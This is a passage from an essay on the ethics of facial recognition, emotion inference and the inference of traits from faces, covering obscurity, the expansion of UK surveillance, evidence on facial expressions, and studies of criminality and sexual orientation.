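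People relied on the high cost of identification to protect them, though it is arguably a poor substitute for a right, since it also protects people who smash windows and a rich enough government could always pay. Legislators had little reason to forbid something that almost nobody could afford to do. If the cost disappears before they pass a law, people lose the protection without anyone having decided that they should.

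### Hartzog and Selinger's argument for a ban

In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), Hartzog and Selinger called the technology "a menace disguised as a gift" and compared it to the Trojan horse. They argued that people would accept it for convenience and for finding missing children, and that governments would end up with unprecedented control.

Part of the objection is specific to faces, which are hard to hide or change and can be read from a distance, and governments already have the databases needed to identify them. Hartzog makes both points in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, citing driving-licence records. In Britain, 86 per cent of people hold a passport. They supplied their photographs in order to travel, but Home Office guidance (2026) sets out how the department's operational teams can request face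 searches of the passport and immigration databases.

Number plates and phone signals also reveal where people go, so facial recognition is not the only threat to obscurity. But a number plate identifies a car, so its owner can avoid that tracking by taking the bus to a demonstration, while facial recognition could still identify them there.

*The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2019) argues that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance, because the risks to an individual are too opaque to judge and because obscurity is partly a collective good. The march illustrates the second reason, since each marcher who agreed to be identified would reduce the protection of those who refused. If 9,900 of the 10,000 marchers agreed, the remaining hundred would stand out, and the police would have far fewer people to investigate.

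The first reason is weaker, because people also accept risks they don't fully understand when they have surgery or take out a mortgage, and the law responds by imposing duties on doctors and lenders. Neither reason applies strongly to a phone that compares its owner's face with a template stored on the phone. Selinger and Hartzog are sceptical of consent even in that case, but they can justify their scepticism only by pointing to what such uses lead to.

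One objection to accurate facial identification is that it normalises surveillance. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) distinguishes "chops", which are serious intrusions that people notice and resist, from "nicks", which are too small to provoke a complaint. Unlocking a phone or boarding a flight with one's face is a nick. As nicks accumulate, people get used to being watched, and courts and legislators see no harm large enough to act on. Intrusions that people would once have considered chops then seem minor.

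The most recent statement of the case, Hartzog and Selinger's *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, combines these claims. It argues that algorithms destroy obscurity technically, normalisation wears down people's wish for it, and American law does not protect it. The article concludes that only a ban is enough. Hartzog and Selinger reject even an exception for emergencies, since they expect any exception to grow until it undoes the ban. They think incentives and human nature make this outcome likely, though not certain. Their argument is therefore a forecast, and the past decade offers some evidence about whether it is a good one.

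### Kaplan's right to obscurity

In *To be a face in the crowd*, the philosopher Shawn Kaplan (2023) reaches a more qualified conclusion that does not depend on a forecast. Kaplan builds on a proposal from The Century Foundation, an American think tank, which warned in 2017 that officials might soon be able to type a name into a search bar and learn where that person had been and whom they had met. Kaplan defines obscurity in public as a form of anonymity in which others can see what someone does but cannot connect it to an identity. Nobody has an unconditional right to this anonymity, because a neighbour may always recognise us in the street, but Kaplan defends two narrower rights.

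The first protects people from having their ordinary movements recorded under their names. A single record, such as a visit to a chemist, reveals little, but thousands can reveal a person's habits, friends and state of mind, which would help an advertiser manipulate that person or an employer reject them. Kaplan argues that collecting such records already imposes a risk, which is unjust unless it serves a justifying purpose and is necessary and proportionate, in answer to the common reply that only misusing the records is wrong.

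Kaplan thinks tracking people by name fails the test of necessity. Police could keep location records without names until a court issued a warrant, and software could look for signs of an imminent attack without identifying anyone. Kaplan says it would be prudent to ban the state from combining video surveillance with facial recognition if the government is unlikely to respect these limits.

Even without names, the proposal's record of everyone's movements would identify a person who travels from the same house to the same desk every morning. Kaplan concedes that officials might subvert the protections, but this weakness would remain even if officials were honest.

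Kaplan also overstates how much surveillance a search requires by claiming that software can reliably find a suspect only if the database contains most citizens' faces. Developers need many faces to train a network, but the trained network can compare faces that were not in its training data. An operator can therefore search for ten people without storing a template of anybody else. A camera that does this and deletes its scans of everyone else avoids most of the risk Kaplan describes, though the objection still applies fully to a system that logs everybody.

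Kaplan's second right protects people at protests, religious services and other gatherings that may attract hostility. Listing those present doesn't prevent anyone from attending, and it reveals nothing intimate, since marchers display their opinions on purpose. Kaplan therefore thinks the wrong is intimidation by a state that could punish people later, rather than a violation of privacy, and that it harms everyone who depends on open dissent. Kaplan cites the steep fall in attendance at New York mosques after people learned that police had aimed cameras at them. Those cameras did not recognise faces, so the case is evidence about surveillance in general, but adding names seems unlikely to frighten people less. Barrett (2020) adds that fear of being watched could hold back young people's emotional and intellectual development.

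If a march turns into a riot, police can apply for a warrant afterwards and search the recordings for the people who committed crimes. Kaplan infers from this that live recognition of a crowd's members never has a legitimate purpose. The argument is persuasive about making a list of protesters, but it doesn't cover police using a camera at the edge of a march to look for one man who has threatened to bomb it.

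### Has the slope been slippery?

British immigration enforcement is close to a test of the forecast, because officials wrote down their purposes at each stage. The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement live facial recognition legal mandate* (November 2025) described a tactic for finding people who return to the country in breach of a deportation order. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document V1.0* set out plans for a "time-limited" trial at one port. PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) reported that two police forces already using the technology would supply the staff and equipment.

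By February 2026, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0* allowed for use at more than one port and added people wanted on warrants for immigration crimes. In October, the department extended the technology to administrative enforcement, which concerns a person's immigration status and does not require a criminal charge (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026). A month later, a year after this progression began, it was reportedly considering its use at transport hubs and public events (IBTimes UK, *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, 2026).

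Perfect matching would not make this expansion safe. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a campaign group, warns that errors in immigration records could lead officers to the wrong people. If a clerk had failed to record a woman's visa, officers might detain her even though the camera had identified her correctly.

Ordinary policing has moved in the same direction. The campaign group Liberty, responding to a government consultation that opened in 2025, reported that more forces had adopted live recognition that year, that the Metropolitan Police had doubled its deployments and installed fixed cameras in Croydon, and that watchlists had included children. Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) took effect in July. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* describes how several forces are also equipping officers to scan faces with a phone.

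American immigration agents already scan faces with phones. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead them to detain or deport a citizen. Fussey recounts that border officials first tested facial recognition to verify passengers flying between Atlanta and Japan, and later used it on migrants at the Mexican border. At the airport, American citizens may decline to take part and officials delete their photographs within 12 hours, but foreigners must take part and officials keep their photographs for 75 years.

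Police have also used facial recognition on protesters. South Wales Police scanned Bridges twice, once at a demonstration against an arms fair. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of a man whom Moscow police had traced after he protested alone on the metro. Officials have reportedly tried to identify peaceful protesters with the Florida system that led police to Robert Dillon, the plaintiff in the ACLU's June lawsuit. Nobody audits that system for misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

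This evidence supports the bureaucratic version of the slippery slope argument much better than the psychological one. Once an agency has cameras, trained staff and a watchlist, it can easily add another category of person, and officials have repeatedly done so, as the British sequence clearly shows. Hartzog and Selinger also make the psychological claim that people who unlock phones with their faces become willing to accept surveillance by the state. The chronology in Britain doesn't fit that claim well, because the Metropolitan Police scanned crowds at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, a year before Apple put face unlocking into the iPhone. Using face unlocking may since have softened opposition, but to show this, researchers would have to follow people's attitudes before and after they started using such products.

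The use of facial recognition does tend to expand, but some places have limited or reversed that expansion. More than 20 American jurisdictions have banned police use, and Detroit's police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the October expansion in Britain came with rules on watchlists and accuracy thresholds.

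### Can rules hold?

The philosopher Seumas Miller and the legal scholar Marcus Smith think that regulated use is compatible with liberal democracy. In their view, privacy and autonomy are important but not absolute, and citizens are also entitled to the state's protection from serious crime. A democracy can respect both if its laws limit identification to sufficiently serious purposes and hold the police accountable for how they use it. Their objection to an authoritarian state's use would be that it lacks those laws.

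Gikay (2026), responding to the same British consultation as Liberty, describes what such regulation might involve. Some categories of offence could never justify a deployment, and an independent body would have to authorise the most sensitive deployments. The police would need permission to search databases they do not own, according to the risk of the search, and people wrongly stopped could complain to a single office. The government's own November 2026 plan, announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), includes an independent watchdog.

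Critics answer that written rules have often failed. The Kentucky detective's department has a policy of treating matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint, and Yu and Wessler describe officers elsewhere ignoring similar policies. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance restricted facial recognition to specific investigations after a crime. According to the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*, police there went on to receive live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network, and made dozens of arrests.

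Miller and Smith could fairly reply that these are failures of enforcement. A department's internal policy is much weaker than a statute with penalties and an outside inspector, and the Kentucky ruling suggests that courts can impose some of the missing constraints. New Orleans is also a difficult example for anyone who favours a ban on use, because its ordinance already prohibited what the police did, and a stricter one would have needed the same enforcement. The police could evade the ordinance because somebody else had built a live recognition network that they could use.

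That favours acting before the network exists, but it does not show that regulation must fail everywhere. A narrow power to look for dangerous people seems defensible where courts are independent and inspectors can see every search. The same power is a threat under a government hostile to dissent, and a country with good safeguards today may later elect one. That government would inherit the cameras and the database, and could repeal the safeguards.

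### From the user back to the builder

Several of these objections apply mainly to users. A detective who arrests a woman without checking whether she was in the state has done the job badly. But a developer shares responsibility for an error when the product's design makes it more likely. The ACLU tested Amazon's software at its default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that it recommended 99 per cent for police work. But Amazon had chosen the default, and could have sold police a version that started at 99. Such errors are a reason to build the product differently, and that reason would disappear if the software stopped making mistakes.

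The loss of obscurity is a reason not to build a system that can name almost anyone, as Clearview AI's can. Such a system needs a huge collection of named faces, and assembling it creates a danger before anyone runs a search. A police force might use it to list demonstrators, and a stalker with access could photograph a woman on a train and learn who she is. Limiting access would reduce the risk, but the people in the collection would be safe only if no future owner, employee or government misused it. Greater accuracy makes this objection stronger. It is the best reason in this debate for not building a system at all, and it also applies to a network that logs every passer-by by name.

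A live camera with a short watchlist is a harder case. It leaves most people anonymous, and a developer could design it to delete scans of anyone not on the list, cap the list's length and keep a record for inspectors. Those limits would make gradual bureaucratic expansion less likely but would not rule it out, since a buyer with enough power can ask for a version without them. Whether to build one for a particular country therefore depends heavily on who could demand that version and whether anybody could refuse.

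The psychological slope is the only one of these arguments that still applies to the matching software in a phone, and it has the thinnest evidence. Hartzog and Selinger would ban that use too. If they are right about how people become accustomed to surveillance, a ban would be worth losing a convenient way to unlock a phone. But so far they have a plausible mechanism and a history that only partly fits it, which is a weak basis for forbidding something millions of people use every day without exposing anyone else.

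## Does emotion inference measure anything, and what if it did?

Software that infers emotion from faces is trained on people's opinions about photographs. Developers collect pictures of faces and, without asking the people in them how they felt, have annotators choose a word for each from a short list, such as "happy", "sad" or "angry". They then adjust a neural network until it usually chooses the same word as the annotators. A reported accuracy of 89 per cent normally means that the software's choice matched the annotators' on 89 per cent of pictures not used in training.

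Many of those people were also acting. For an early dataset, released in 1998, ten Japanese women performed six expressions on request. Later developers took clips from films or searched the web for emotional keywords. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined about 380 images from each of two popular web collections, AffectNet and RAF-DB, which supposedly show natural expressions. They judged 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They relied on rough signs of posing, such as a plain studio background, a recognisable film actor or a smile that did not raise the cheeks. They also drew equal numbers from each emotion category, so the percentages don't apply exactly to the full collections, where happy faces are the most common. But software does worse on spontaneous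 expressions than on posed ones, so even a smaller share of posed images would make test scores a poor guide to how a product performs in an office.

Khan and Stinson then ran a leading model from each collection on a third set of faces. Among the white people whom the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4 per cent were visibly smiling. The figure was 33 per cent for Black people and 37.7 per cent for Southeast Asian people. Part of the gap could arise because some groups smiled more often in the test photographs. Still, a model that labels a smiling person angry has usually failed even to reproduce a human observer's judgment.

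### What the label refers to

A waitress who smiles at a rude customer may feel angry while conveying friendliness, and a colleague watching her may perceive strain. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes the emotion a person feels from the one they are trying to convey and the one an observer perceives. Annotators record what they perceive, so a network trained on their labels can predict that people would call a face angry, but vendors often market this prediction as a finding that the person is angry. Mohammad thinks no machine can ever infer someone's true emotional state.

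*The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* describes an art installation by Shen (2026) that exaggerates the substitution of a measurement for a feeling. Its software calculates a confidence score for whether a person is in front of the camera, and the screen shows that score as a percentage next to the word "Happy". Commercial products do measure something about the face, but they too need a theory to infer a feeling from that measurement.

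Most developers have taken that theory from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed that six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) have expressions that people everywhere share. On this view, anger tends to produce a furrowed brow, wide eyes and tight lips, and this pattern remains a usable sign of anger even though people may suppress or exaggerate it because of manners or culture. Microsoft, which has since withdrawn its emotion-inference product, once told customers that emotions were "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

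Lisa Feldman Barrett, also a psychologist, argues that people construct emotions from their bodily state, past experience, the situation and the concepts their culture has taught them. On this view, "anger" names a varied collection of episodes with no standard facial expression. An angry person may scowl at an obstacle, laugh at it or go still, depending on what would help. If Barrett is right, software that looks only at the face misses much of what makes an episode anger.

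Other theories fall between these or cut across them. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea that separate parts of an expression reflect separate judgements about a situation. Alan Fridlund holds that facial expressions are social messages, so a smile shows what someone wants from the people present. Khan and Stinson urge developers to adopt this view and present their software as reading deliberate signals, which would make it more suitable for communication than for security.

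The disagreement is partly about how closely facial movements match emotions. Even Dacher Keltner, who defends universal expression, has written with a colleague that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotional experience. People building these systems need to know how loose the correspondence is.

### How often people scowl when they are angry

In a typical experiment, researchers show volunteers a film clip meant to provoke an emotion, ask them what they feel and record how their faces move. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research to assess whether any expression can serve as a diagnostic sign of an emotion. To be a sign of anger, a scowl would have to be reliable, meaning angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning people who are not angry rarely do. Both would also have to hold across situations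 and cultures.

The review relied partly on an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) reported similar results in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* On average, the predicted face appeared with the emotion 13 per cent of the time when they counted only complete expressions and 23 per cent when they included partial ones, and the correlation was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

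A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would be larger still if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not excluded some studies, such as those of amusement. This is a good answer to the claim that faces and feelings are unrelated. But effects in social psychology are mostly small, and a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation (0.30 squared). A relationship of that size can support a theory, but it is too weak for a manager to use to identify which employee is angry.

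The manager wants to know how likely it is that someone who scowls is angry. As with alerts from a police camera, that depends on how many signals are false and how many are true. Suppose a camera watches call-centre staff at 1,000 moments, in 100 of which the person is angry. If people scowl in 23 per cent of the angry moments and 5 per cent of the others, the camera will record 23 angry scowls and 45 with other causes, such as concentration, confusion or bright light. Only about a third of the scowls would indicate anger, and the camera would miss 77 of the 100 angry moments, even if it identified every facial movement correctly. The 5 per cent is invented, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without the emotion, a figure that a vendor needs to support a claim to detect anger.

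Defenders of the basic-emotion view can object that film clips in a laboratory provoke weak feelings and that volunteers may describe them badly. Barrett and colleagues partly concede this, since they say no objective measure can identify an emotion. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. The link between face and feeling could therefore be stronger than the experiments suggest. But a company that wants to prove its product works has the same problem, because it has no better measure to check its labels against.

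Evidence that people recognise the same expressions everywhere has a different weakness, which is that researchers often got it by asking participants to match a posed face to an emotion word or a short story. Barrett and colleagues report that this method can produce agreement even about invented emotions with made-up expressions. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal recognition. People don't consistently produce the standard faces either. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, volunteers could copy the standard expressions from photographs, but they clearly produced only the happy and surprised ones when responding to scenarios. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate consistency.

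### Six million videos

The largest study on the other side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used neural networks to look for 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and to record each video's context, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. Each expression was more common in some contexts than others, and 70 per cent of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. In an article by Anwar for the University of California, Keltner said the result "supports Darwin's theory" that emotional expression is universal.

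The study is good evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary local customs. It is less useful to someone building an emotion-inference system, because it links faces to occasions, not to feelings. A guest may be miserable while smiling throughout a wedding, and the study would still correctly record a smile at a wedding. The network had also learned its 16 categories from English speakers in India, as ZME Science reported, so one group's way of labelling faces shaped which expressions it could detect elsewhere.

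A later project, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), did ask people how they felt. It collected 45,231 recordings of people watching short videos, along with each viewer's account of their emotions. The researchers used the faces to predict the average emotion that each video evoked. Predictions from a single viewer's face correlated with that average at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Combining the faces of many viewers raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for the limited number of participants.

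Averaging helps because one viewer's quirks cancel out another's. If a single recording captures a share *v* of the relevant variation in expression, then *N* recordings capture

N × v / (1 − v + N × v)

In the American sample *v* was 0.145, so twenty viewers would capture about 77 per cent. A film studio could therefore learn which scene amuses audiences but would learn little about whether a particular viewer is amused. Even these results may be too favourable, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, which people at work seldom do. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-related AI and so has an interest in the answer, but they reported the weak individual results openly.

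Cowen's group has also found that people agree in detail about what faces convey. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions and rate their meaning, and identified 28 distinct dimensions in the ratings. This supports software that predicts how others will interpret a face, but it doesn't show that their interpretation matches what the person feels.

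### Can more data settle what someone feels?

A developer might hope that larger models and more labels will eventually remove the uncertainty. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that part of it will always remain. The argument starts from the fact that annotators disagree. For an item *x*, which might be a face or a sentence, let θ be the list of probabilities that a randomly chosen annotator would give it each available label. Inoshita calls this list the item's meaning distribution. One measure of how mixed it is, D, adds up the squares of the probabilities and subtracts the sum from 1:

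D(θ) = 1 − (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_K²)

D is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators would disagree. In Inoshita's example, two of five annotators call a text "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". If those proportions held for the whole population, D would be 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64.

A small panel tends to make opinion look more uniform than it is. With this measure, five annotators show on average only four-fifths of the true disagreement. Inoshita calls this shortfall reducible because it shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The disagreement in the population, D(θ), is irreducible because adding annotators doesn't change it. Five votes also aren't enough to tell whether opinion is split or the panel was unrepresentative. If software then labels the text "confused" with high confidence, the text may still be just as ambiguous.

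Inoshita cites recent results that fit this account, from studies Inoshita co-authored. Large language models reproduced the labels people give to emotional text but not the spread of opinion behind them. In software that labels faces, the uncertainty due to ambiguous expressions did not shrink as the training data grew.

None of this shows who ought to have the last word about an emotion, so Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about a quantity the system cannot recover even in principle. A kitchen scale marked in grams, for example, should not settle a dispute about half a gram. Inoshita argues that the final interpretation should be left to the person who has the emotion, because that person knows the most about the context and because a wrong label from outside can distort how people understand themselves. Inoshita calls this "affective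 sovereignty", a term taken from earlier work by Kim.

The mathematics supports this conclusion less than it seems to. People may be able to measure disagreement even though it will never vanish. By Inoshita's definition, a large enough panel would reveal the distribution to any desired precision. Inoshita's evidence of failure concerns panels of realistic size, but the moral premise requires that recovering the distribution be impossible in principle.

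The distribution also describes observers. Imagine a man with a heavy brow whom every annotator would call angry when he is calm. Because the annotators agree, D is zero, and Inoshita allows a system some limited authority where disagreement is negligible. The argument from disagreement therefore gives the least protection to someone whom everybody misreads. A better reason to believe him when he says he is calm is that he knows how his morning has gone, which would be a good reason even if annotators never disagreed.

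Inoshita treats emotion measurement as already ubiquitous and asks that people be able to correct or reject the labels they receive, but doesn't conclude that developers should stop. Leslie objected to the same assumption of inevitability in the debate about facial recognition. A right of correction is worth having, but it wouldn't much help an applicant whom an employer had already rejected because of the label.

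### A dilemma for the builder

One argument against building emotion-inference systems is a dilemma. If the software cannot detect what people feel, its builder is selling a false measurement, and if it can, it exposes feelings that people have not chosen to reveal. Making the software more accurate doesn't resolve the dilemma, because it would then expose more of what people feel.

Accuracy comes in degrees, so the same product can both expose people's real feelings and misread them. The imaginary call-centre camera would expose 23 moments of real anger and wrongly accuse people of anger in 45 others. Some products may deserve neither complaint, and a defender of emotion inference has to find them.

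### Could the measurement become true?

Barrett and colleagues say it is "premature" to draw conclusions about feelings from facial movements, but they don't rule out that machines could someday infer emotion. They suggest that researchers follow individuals through many situations and combine their facial movements with posture, gait, tone of voice, heart activity, gaze and brain recordings. A model built for one person might then infer emotion where a universal model fails.

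This is a reasonable research programme with volunteers. As a product it would be alarming, because the builder could make the measurement valid only by intruding on the person and recording almost everything about them. An employer who wanted a trustworthy anger detector would have to monitor an employee's body and surroundings for months.

Averaging many recordings of one employee requires no extra sensors, but it can't remove an error that recurs in every recording. The formula above applies only when errors differ from one recording to the next. A heavy brow is there every day, so a thousand recordings of the same man would only increase the software's confidence score for the wrong emotion.

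Emotion inference is easier to defend when the task is narrow. Mohammad doubts that machines can know a person's true feelings, but thinks they can infer small aspects of emotion well enough to be useful, much as translation software is useful without understanding what a speaker wants. A camera that waits for everyone to smile only has to detect smiles. Software that warns drowsy drivers can respond to drooping eyelids, and some clinical tools may need only a record of movement. Audience research can use averages, which Cowen's 2024 study found to be informative. These products can't fairly be called false as long as the vendor describes what they measure.

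Some emotion-inference products would lose their market if they were described honestly. Leslie reported in 2020 that companies were selling emotion detection to vet job candidates, detect insurance fraud, monitor pupils' attention and assess whether suspects were lying. An insurer pays for the inference that a claimant is dishonest, which the evidence doesn't support, and would have little use for a report that the claimant's eyebrows moved. Customers buy products like these for the false claim, which is a strong reason not to build them.

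Luke Stark, who compared facial recognition to plutonium, and Jesse Hoey argued in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) that designers choose both a theory of what emotions are and a type of data to stand in for them, and that these choices shape a system's ethical effects. A convenient model of emotion isn't true just because engineers agree on it. A developer who adopts Ekman's theory will treat a still face as a sign of calm or concealment, while one who adopts Barrett's would allow that the person may be furious and have no reason to show it.

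### People read faces too

A defender of emotion inference may answer the exposure objection by pointing out that people read one another's faces all day. We don't think a friend violates our privacy by noticing that we look sad, so the defender may ask why the same inference is wrong when a computer makes it.

People have some control over which of their feelings others see. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult gave preschool children a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something like a broken pair of sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, although their slumped shoulders and lowered eyes suggested disappointment. Children learn early that they can feel something without showing it, and people hide their feelings to be kind, keep a job or avoid a fight. Software that reliably detected the feeling behind a polite smile would take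 away their freedom to do so.

An observant friend can also see through a smile, but can ask what is wrong or tactfully say nothing, and will probably forget about it. An employer's software can monitor hundreds of people at once, keep a record and send it to someone who was not there. The employees cannot monitor the employer in return and may be unable to refuse. These differences in scale, permanence and power explain why an inference that is harmless when a friend makes it can be oppressive in a workplace. The European Union now restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

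Some lawyers and philosophers would protect people with a right to mental privacy. According to Inoshita, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed it in 2017 as one of four new human rights in response to technologies that act on the mind, alongside cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The right is easiest to understand for brain scanners, which obtain information nobody could otherwise see. But faces are already visible, and a right against all inference from visible behaviour would prohibit ordinary perception. A workable right would have to restrict the systematic collection of such inferences, much as Kaplan's right to obscurity restricts the recording of people's movements.

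Fridlund's theory complicates the objection, because if a face shows only what its owner wants to convey, reading it exposes nothing hidden. But people direct their expressions at particular people. A nurse who grimaces at a colleague behind a manager's back has chosen to reveal her opinion to the colleague, and using a camera to report the grimace to the manager overrides that choice.

Emotion inference can also expose people without reading individuals accurately. Since averages over many faces are informative, an official could film the audience at a speech and learn which passages it disliked. This wouldn't reveal any one person's secrets, but the government would learn something the audience as a whole might have preferred to hide. Frightened people would probably hide their reactions better than Cowen's volunteers, who were trying to be expressive. Still, this kind of exposure is closer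 to practical than the mind-reading that critics usually fear.

Consent removes much of the exposure objection when people can refuse without penalty. Paid volunteers who let a studio film them watching a comedy have given up no privacy they wanted to keep. The objection is strongest when the person watching has power over the person watched, and customers with that power are often the ones who most want readings of individuals.

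### Leslie's prediction society

Leslie's worry goes beyond particular employers and officials. The philosopher Michel Foucault described a disciplinary society in which constant observation teaches people to behave normally. Foucault's subjects could still resist, and the system existed because some of them deviated. Leslie imagines a "prediction society" in which they could not resist. Systems that inferred each person's emotions, intentions and traits would anticipate unusual behaviour and steer the person away from it before it occurred. People would lose the open-ended exchanges with others through which they form their characters, and democracy would no longer have citizens who could act unpredictably.

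Leslie calls this speculative scenario a "horror story" and offers it as a warning. It is hard to reconcile with the rest of Leslie's case. To prevent deviation at its source, the systems would have to predict individuals extremely well, yet Leslie argues that emotion-detection software fails even at its basic function. The weak individual results in Cowen's 2024 study make the scenario look unlikely for software that relies on the face.

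A milder version of this can happen even if the system is inaccurate. If a call centre scores its staff on how happy they look, they will learn to produce whatever expression is scored as a smile, including those who were already cheerful in some less visible way. Shen's installation briefly puts visitors in this position by instructing them to smile and then judging whether they have complied. Shen leaves open the empirical question of whether months of such treatment would change what people feel or only their expressions. Staff would have a complaint in either case, because they would spend their working day performing for a machine that cannot tell whether they are happy.

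## Is it legitimate to research character traits from faces?

Emotion inference is hard to test partly because there is no record of what a person felt at a given moment. Some lasting traits seem easier to test. Courts record convictions, and a dating profile shows whether a man is looking for men or women, so researchers can check predictions made from faces against more than an observer's opinion. But it is hard to tell whether the software used the face or something else in the photograph.

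### Criminals and their photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016) collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men without beards or scars. The photographs of 730 "criminals" came from police sources and those of 1,126 "non-criminals" from the web. Wu and Zhang cropped out clothes and backgrounds, converted the pictures to greyscale and trained four kinds of classifier. The best, a neural network, labelled 89.51 per cent of the men correctly. Wu and Zhang presented this as evidence for "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

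Several of the paper's figures are misleading or inconsistent. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The paper counts 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which adds up to 771 criminals, not the 730 it reports. It describes the group as convicted, but 330 were wanted suspects. It also reports that criminals' upper lips curve 23.4 per cent more than other men's and that an angle between nose and mouth is 19.6 per cent smaller, but according to its own averages, the two percentages are swapped.

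The main confound is the source of the photographs. The criminals' pictures were government identity portraits, while most of the non-criminals' came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agencies. A man posing for his firm's website has a reason to look approachable. When critics suggested that the software had only detected smiles, Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles but found the non-criminals "somewhat more relaxed".

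Wu and Zhang tried to rule out such explanations. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, and they concluded that the two groups really differ. But random labels mix police and web photographs in both groups, so this test removes the difference in source along with any difference in criminality. They also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and the network still scored 77 per cent, but such noise would not hide differences in expression, such as a relaxed mouth.

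*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) showed how easily a classifier can seem to detect criminality when it is detecting where the pictures came from. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 pictures from a public collection of faces, and it told the two apart with 95.86 per cent accuracy. It then labelled as criminal 63 per cent of 689 pictures from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. They were criticising a 2020 paper by Hashemi and Hall, which had reported 97 per cent accuracy using scanned mugshots as the criminals and pictures from five other collections as the non-criminals. The journal later retracted that paper because Hashemi and Hall had not sought ethics approval, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out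 Dangerous Nonsense*.

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that the task is impossible in principle. They imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. No change in his face marks when he becomes a criminal, and marijuana users can become criminals, or stop being criminals, when the law changes. This is a good argument against the idea of a criminal face, but it doesn't rule out a correlation between faces and convictions. Courts convict far more men than women, and software can usually identify a person's sex from a photograph, so it could predict convictions slightly better than chance without detecting any criminal nature. Its predictions would also reflect whom the police tend to arrest.

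Even a correlation as strong as the one Wu and Zhang reported would be of little use to the police. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, they calculate the chance that a man whom their network flags is a criminal, taking China's crime rate as 0.36 per cent and the rate of false alarms as 7 per cent:

(0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4 per cent

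The 0.89 is the network's overall accuracy, but the formula needs the share of criminals it recognised. Wu and Zhang's other figures put that share at about 84 per cent, which lowers the answer only to 4.2 per cent. They oppose any practical use of the method and say they were satisfying their curiosity.

### What 91 per cent means

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans* (2018), Wang and Kosinski tested whether software could tell from photographs whether people were gay or straight. They used 35,326 pictures from a US dating website, all of white people who had stated their orientation. An existing face recognition network turned each picture into a template, and a simpler statistical model learned which templates went with which orientation. Its accuracy was 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women with one picture per person, and 91 and 83 per cent with five. Human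 judges scored 61 and 54 per cent.

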